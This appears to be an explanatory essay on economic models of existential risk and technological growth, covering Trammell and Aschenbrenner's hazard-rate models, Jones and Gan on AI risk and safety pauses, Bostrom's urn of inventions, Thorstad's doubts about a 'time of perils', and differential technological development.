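Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology passes through level *A*. Dividing by Ȧ gives the time spent at each level, so each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by that time. In the example, a hazard rate of 0.1% for 200 years gives an *X* of 0.2, and e^(−0.2) is 82%.

Speed appears only in the denominator, so going faster through any range of levels lowers the risk from that range, even if the next levels are more dangerous than the present one. People living through the acceleration would see the danger rise, but humanity would have had to pass through those levels anyway.

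If the hazard rate never falls close to zero, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. A temporary acceleration therefore either helps or makes no difference. A permanent one can do more, because it may make an infinite *X* finite. If a disaster instead sent the world back to the technology of 1924, the yearly risk might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one would presumably end in catastrophe. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* adds that society would keep changing even if technology stopped advancing, though it also says that progress may sometimes be more dangerous than stasis.

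This version of the model gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that accelerating on the basis of this version alone would mean acting in "blind hope".

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Their second version supplies a reason. A planner decides what fraction *x* of potential consumption people enjoy, and gives up the rest to reduce risk, by banning dangerous processes or paying for protection. The hazard rate is

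δ = δ̄ × *A*^α × *x*^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. They assume that α is positive, so technology makes the world more dangerous unless people respond. They also assume that β is greater than α, so a society that held its consumption steady and put all further growth into safety would become safer. Without that assumption, nothing short of giving up consumption altogether would save anyone.

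While people are poor, they value extra consumption more than extra safety, so they accept every new technology and the hazard rate rises. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Eventually they start giving up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

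Whether the fall is fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit is divided by 2^γ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that humanity can survive forever in this model only if γ is above 1. Wealth can then raise well-being only up to a limit, so safety becomes steadily more important relative to consumption. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, which still adds up to infinity over time, and if γ is below 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero.

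They illustrate the curve with a simulation that starts in 1949 and has 2% growth a year, a γ of 1.5, an α of 1 and a β of 2. They chose the other parameters so that today's hazard rate is about 0.1% a year, the figure in the Stern Review, and so that it peaks about 25 years from now. The date of the peak is therefore an input and shouldn't count as a forecast. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

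A sudden jump ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. But by a rough calculation, it first raises the risk, from 3.2% to 3.7% over the next 25 years, so anyone who cares only about that period would oppose it.

The simulation also requires large sacrifices. Once people start giving up consumption for safety, *x* falls by at least 1.2% a year, so a century later they consume at most about 30% of what they could. Their consumption still grows, but at roughly 0.8% a year instead of 2%. Growth helps in this model largely because it brings severe regulation sooner, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies.

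*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019), an early draft, had already described such a curve, but only for some parameter values. If danger grew quickly with the economy and returns to research diminished steeply, catastrophe could be unavoidable.

### Rival countries instead of one planner

The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that it assumes one decision for the whole world. Real countries compete, and rivalry can lead them to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, gives an economic reason why countries do not act as one. A country that pays to reduce the risk of extinction protects everyone, including people not yet born, but bears the whole cost itself, so each government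 would rather have the others pay.

In the 2024 formula, once people are spending on safety, the hazard rate they accept is proportional to the value they put on survival raised to the power −β/(β + γ − 1). This exponent is −0.8 in the simulation. A government that counted only a tenth of the benefits of survival would therefore accept a hazard rate about six times as high and start spending on safety much later, which would lower the chance of survival from 65% to roughly 10% or less.

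The rate would still rise and then fall, and faster growth would still improve the odds of survival, but those odds would be far worse to begin with. In this model, the case for growth holds even if governments are selfish, as long as they respond to danger in proportion to what they stand to lose. The conclusion changes if safeguards don't respond to growth at all.

### Technology that outruns its safeguards

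Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of this themselves. The hazard rate is *A* multiplied by *x*, as before, but now *x* stands for safety policies that improve at their own pace:

*x* = (1 + *t*)^(−2) and *A* = (1 + *t*)^*k*

so the cumulative risk is

*X* = ∫ (1 + *t*)^(*k*−2) d*t*

When *k* is 0.5, *X* is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is 14%. Raising *k* to 1.5 makes technology advance faster without changing the safeguards. The hazard rate still falls, but only in proportion to 1/√(1 + *t*). That is too slow to keep *X* finite, so the chance of surviving forever drops to zero.

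The basic model gave the opposite result because everything that affected the danger sped up together. Some safeguards, such as vaccines and systems for detecting disease, probably do speed up with technology. Others, such as building trust between rival powers and passing laws, may take just as long however fast technology advances. The case for acceleration depends on the assumption that the most important safeguards speed up with technology.

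### When haste adds danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by multiplying the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, where ζ (zeta) measures how strongly speed adds to the danger. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same, as in the example of ten inventions whose risks don't depend on haste. In the careless version, where doubling the speed doubles each invention's risk, ζ is 2.

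Without a policy response, faster growth raises total transition risk whenever ζ is above 1. With an ideal planner who is already giving up some consumption for safety, the threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the simulation's values. At ζ = 2, briefly doubling the speed of growth would then cut the risk from that stretch of growth by about a third instead of doubling it, because the planner tightens the rules in response to the extra danger.

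This large effect comes from one formula, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the formula exaggerates it. In the formula, a single sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time, so controlling risks takes less sacrifice when they occur together. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way, since one system covers any number of laboratories, but protective equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own.

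The 2024 version of the paper concluded that acceleration typically lowers risk unless policy fails badly or speed itself is dangerous. In the rewritten version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025, updated January 2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate minimises total risk. They find that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, quotes a passage that explains why this rate may also be finite. If danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth adds transition risk while it removes state risk, and the best rate balances the two.

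Combining the two earlier examples shows how their risks balance. In the combined example, humanity has to get through both the 200-year stage and the ten inventions, and each invention's risk is proportional to the speed of progress.

| Speed of progress | Survives the dangerous stage | Survives the ten inventions | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Half the present speed | 67% | 90% | 61% |
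| Present speed | 82% | 82% | 67% |
| Twice the present speed | 90% | 66% | 60% |
| Four times the present speed | 95% | 43% | 41% |

The present speed happens to be best in this example because the two risks are equal. If the yearly risk in the dangerous stage were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the best speed would be about a third of the present speed.

2PM takes the new version to mean that people should outrun risk instead of waiting for it to pass. That doesn't follow, because a positive best speed rules out stopping forever but could still be much slower than today's.

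### How much risk wealth is worth

The Stanford economist Chad Jones assumes that stopping development is safe. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each new technology has a small chance of killing everyone, and *The AI Dilemma* (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. In these models, speed does not affect the total risk. People choose only how far to go and whether the extra wealth is worth the danger.

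According to the newsletter article *AI acceleration*, Jones finds that for people who care a lot about risk, even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. This is because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. Suppose a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, the ratio that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present day. With a γ of 2, people already have 80% of the highest possible well-being. Infinite wealth would add only the remaining 20%, so it would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 20%. With a γ of 3, the limit is 11%. With a γ of 1, there is no ceiling, and enough wealth would justify almost any risk. Even these limits are too high, because people would keep getting richer without AI, only more slowly.

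Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens lives. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, but could live another 80 with such AI, might accept up to a 50% risk of dying immediately if only the expected number of years mattered. This reasoning treats extinction as the deaths of everyone now alive and leaves out the people who would have lived later.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare futures with and without AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. They expect such AI could raise growth towards 20% to 30% a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing. But with a realistic aversion to risk, the planner in their model would pay a great deal to make the AI safer, and may prefer not to build it if the risk of extinction can't be eliminated. That preference reverses only if well-being has no ceiling, and even then the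 planner would pay heavily for safety.

Jones's follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, estimates that willingness to pay. The Australian Treasury lecture reports that some of his calculations justify spending 1% of national income a year without counting future generations, and that his baseline figure is above 8%.

These results conflict with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's less than they seem, because the two sides disagree mostly about how safe it is to stop. If existing dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year and advanced AI would end them, refusing an AI with a one-off 5% risk is safer for the first 51 years, after which the accumulated risk from existing dangers exceeds 5%. For an AI with a 20% risk, the break-even point comes after 223 years. But hardly anyone proposes refusing AI forever. The practical proposal is to delay it until it is safer, and that depends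 on what people can learn in the meantime.

### What a pause would have to achieve

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this for a single AI company. The period modelled runs from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it beats top human experts at virtually every mental task, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both the risk from the current AI model and the risk of moving to a stronger one.

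Pausing for a month is worthwhile if

*m* × *R* > *w*

where *m* is the rate at which safety research cuts all later risk, *R* is the cumulative risk still ahead, and *w* is the monthly risk of standing still. At the start of Gan's main scenario, *m* is 0.086 and *R* is 1.386, so the benefit is about 0.119. The cost, *w*, is 0.002 because the first models are not very dangerous. Safety research would have to be about fifty times less productive before an early month stopped being worth it.

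Near the end, from about month 16, an extra month at the usual level of safety research starts to add more risk than it removes. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when the models in use are already hazardous and little of the risk is left to prevent.

Under the best of Gan's policies, the company spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and most of the rest can go to safety research. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. The policy costs 13% of the value of the company's services over five years.

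If safety research achieves nothing, a steady slowdown raises the risk, because the company spends more time with dangerous models and learns nothing from it. Two of the slower schedules that Gan tests would raise the risk by 5.4 and 16.8 percentage points.

The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and "catastrophe" here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. The productivity figure comes from the group's further judgement that strict limits on risk could cut the 75% to 40%. The scenario therefore mainly shows what those judgements imply. Its more lasting result is that the value of a pause depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured.

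### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a danger that wealth and research might not remove. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care. Building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have built one by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, cities might soon have been destroyed.

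Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its hardest coordination problems, and there are always a few people who would use a destructive technology. Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so a technology that causes devastation need not cause an existential catastrophe.

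Drawing faster or slower does not by itself change the total risk from such an urn. If each invention has a 1% chance of being a black ball, the chance of at least one in a hundred draws is 63%, whether they take a decade or a millennium. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so their planner can always increase safety by making a larger sacrifice. A black ball would violate that assumption, since no sacrifice within the planner's means would reduce the danger.

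The remedies Bostrom considers are very effective policing, including surveillance of almost everyone, and strong global governance. If these would take decades to negotiate however fast technology advances, that is a reason for slower progress. They would also create a new danger, because a government with that much power could become a permanent dictatorship.

### Doubts about the time of perils

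The case for acceleration depends on humanity being able to reach a safe period. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent this. Thorstad, who thinks the published risk figures are too high, also doubts that the danger will end.

His argument starts with the case in which the risk doesn't fall. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries. With Ord's figure of one in six, that is five. Removing all risk from the present century would raise the expected number to six. The gain is one century whatever the value of *r*, so a high risk doesn't make reducing it more valuable. But if the risk fell to 0.01% a century after this one, humanity could expect roughly 10,000 more centuries, and removing a one-in-six risk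 now would add about 1,700 centuries to the expected number. The view that preventing extinction has astronomical value therefore depends on the time of perils being real.

Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as the best argument for it, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper *High risk, low reward*. He objects that Aschenbrenner's early model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Consuming less would reduce carbon emissions, but it wouldn't make a pathogen harder to design.

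In the 2024 version, danger rises with the level of technology, which partly addresses his criticism. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this change makes the model robust to it, but they still assume that giving up enough consumption will bring the danger as low as people like. That is plausible for risks that money can reduce, for example through better air filtration or safer laboratories, but much less plausible for risks from knowledge that anyone can copy once it exists.

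Doubts about the time of perils also affect how fast we should want technology to develop. If no safe period is coming, the chance of surviving for ever is zero at any speed, but acceleration can shorten the time that humanity has. A civilisation that stayed at a yearly risk of 0.1% would last 1,000 years on average. If it developed a technology that permanently raised the yearly risk to 0.5%, it would last about 200. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that growth can lower a civilisation's life expectancy in this way when γ is below 1.

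### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development, the policy Bostrom recommended in 2002, avoids much of this dispute because it changes the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology will appear in 50 years, a complete defence against it will appear in 250, and the yearly risk between the two is again 0.1%.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of survival |
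|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 50 | Year 250 | 200 | 82% |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 25 | Year 125 | 100 | 90% |
| Everything half as fast | Year 100 | Year 500 | 400 | 67% |
| Only the defence twice as fast | Year 50 | Year 125 | 75 | 93% |
| Only the danger 200 years later | Year 250 | Year 250 | 0 | 100% |

Speeding up all technology shortens the period of exposure but cannot eliminate it, because the dangerous technology still arrives before the protective one. Developing the protective technology first can avoid that period altogether, and it also reduces transition risk, since a laboratory that already has good containment can run the same experiment more safely. This works whether γ is above or below 1, because it doesn't require waiting until society is rich enough to care about safety.

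Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than speeding or slowing research as a whole. Their results apply to changing the speed of all research at once, and few governments have a policy that does this. The Australian Treasury lecture's central issue is which kinds of innovation take place. Companies earn money from new capabilities, while much of the benefit of a defence goes to people who didn't pay for it, so without intervention defences tend to come late. The lecture's examples of useful defences include detection systems that work on any pathogen and vaccine methods that scientists can quickly adapt to a new disease.

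Someone still has to tell the two kinds of technology apart. A model that predicts how a virus escapes immunity could help both vaccine designers and attackers, and a method for moving large asteroids could protect Earth or threaten it. Gan points out that regulators can detect large amounts of computing power but find it harder to distinguish AI safety research from capabilities research.

Researchers may also have to let a danger grow for a while before they can study it and develop a defence. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a year-long pause is at the start. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful later, the best time moves to the ninth month.

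### What could test the assumptions

The models contradict one another mostly because of their assumptions, and data could test some of these.

| Result | Assumption behind it | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth lowers total risk | Most danger comes from technologies that already exist | Whether near misses become more common with each passing year or with each new invention |
| Risk rises and then falls | γ is above 1, and governments act on what people would pay | How the value people place on safety, and their spending on shared protection, change with income |
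| Faster growth removes any chance of survival | Safeguards improve at a fixed pace | How long rules and defences take to follow a new technology, now and in the past |
| Refusing risky AI is best | Stopping is safe, and well-being has a ceiling | The yearly risk from existing weapons, and the same evidence on γ |
| An early pause makes AI safer | Safety research is productive and its results last | Whether methods developed on one model reduce failures in much stronger ones |
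| Progress eventually brings devastation | The urn contains a black ball | How cheaply small groups can cause great harm, though only a black ball would settle it |

There is already some evidence on the second row. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* notes that health care's share of spending has grown as societies have become richer, and that research on alternative energy has risen sharply. Both trends fit the idea that richer people buy more safety. But health care mostly protects the person who receives it, so people may willingly pay for it and still leave others to pay for preventing extinction. Energy research is a better comparison for extinction prevention because everyone shares the benefit of a cooler climate.

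Direct spending on reducing existential risk was about $100 million in 2020 by Ord's estimate, or roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is far too low because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that people do mainly to prevent smaller disasters. Even if spending is low today, that wouldn't refute their model, because in their simulation another 25 years pass before anyone gives up anything for safety. A society that had become several times richer and still spent almost nothing on safety would be much stronger evidence against it.

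The nuclear record has examples of both state and transition risk. The close calls of 1962 and 1983 involved weapons that countries had already deployed, while Castle Bravo went wrong because the design was new. Laboratories could supply far more data on whether haste adds danger. If they doubled their pace, ζ would be about 1 if accidents per experiment stayed the same and about 2 if accidents per experiment also doubled. These figures would describe ordinary accidents, and someone would still have to judge whether the rare accidents that could kill millions follow the same rule.
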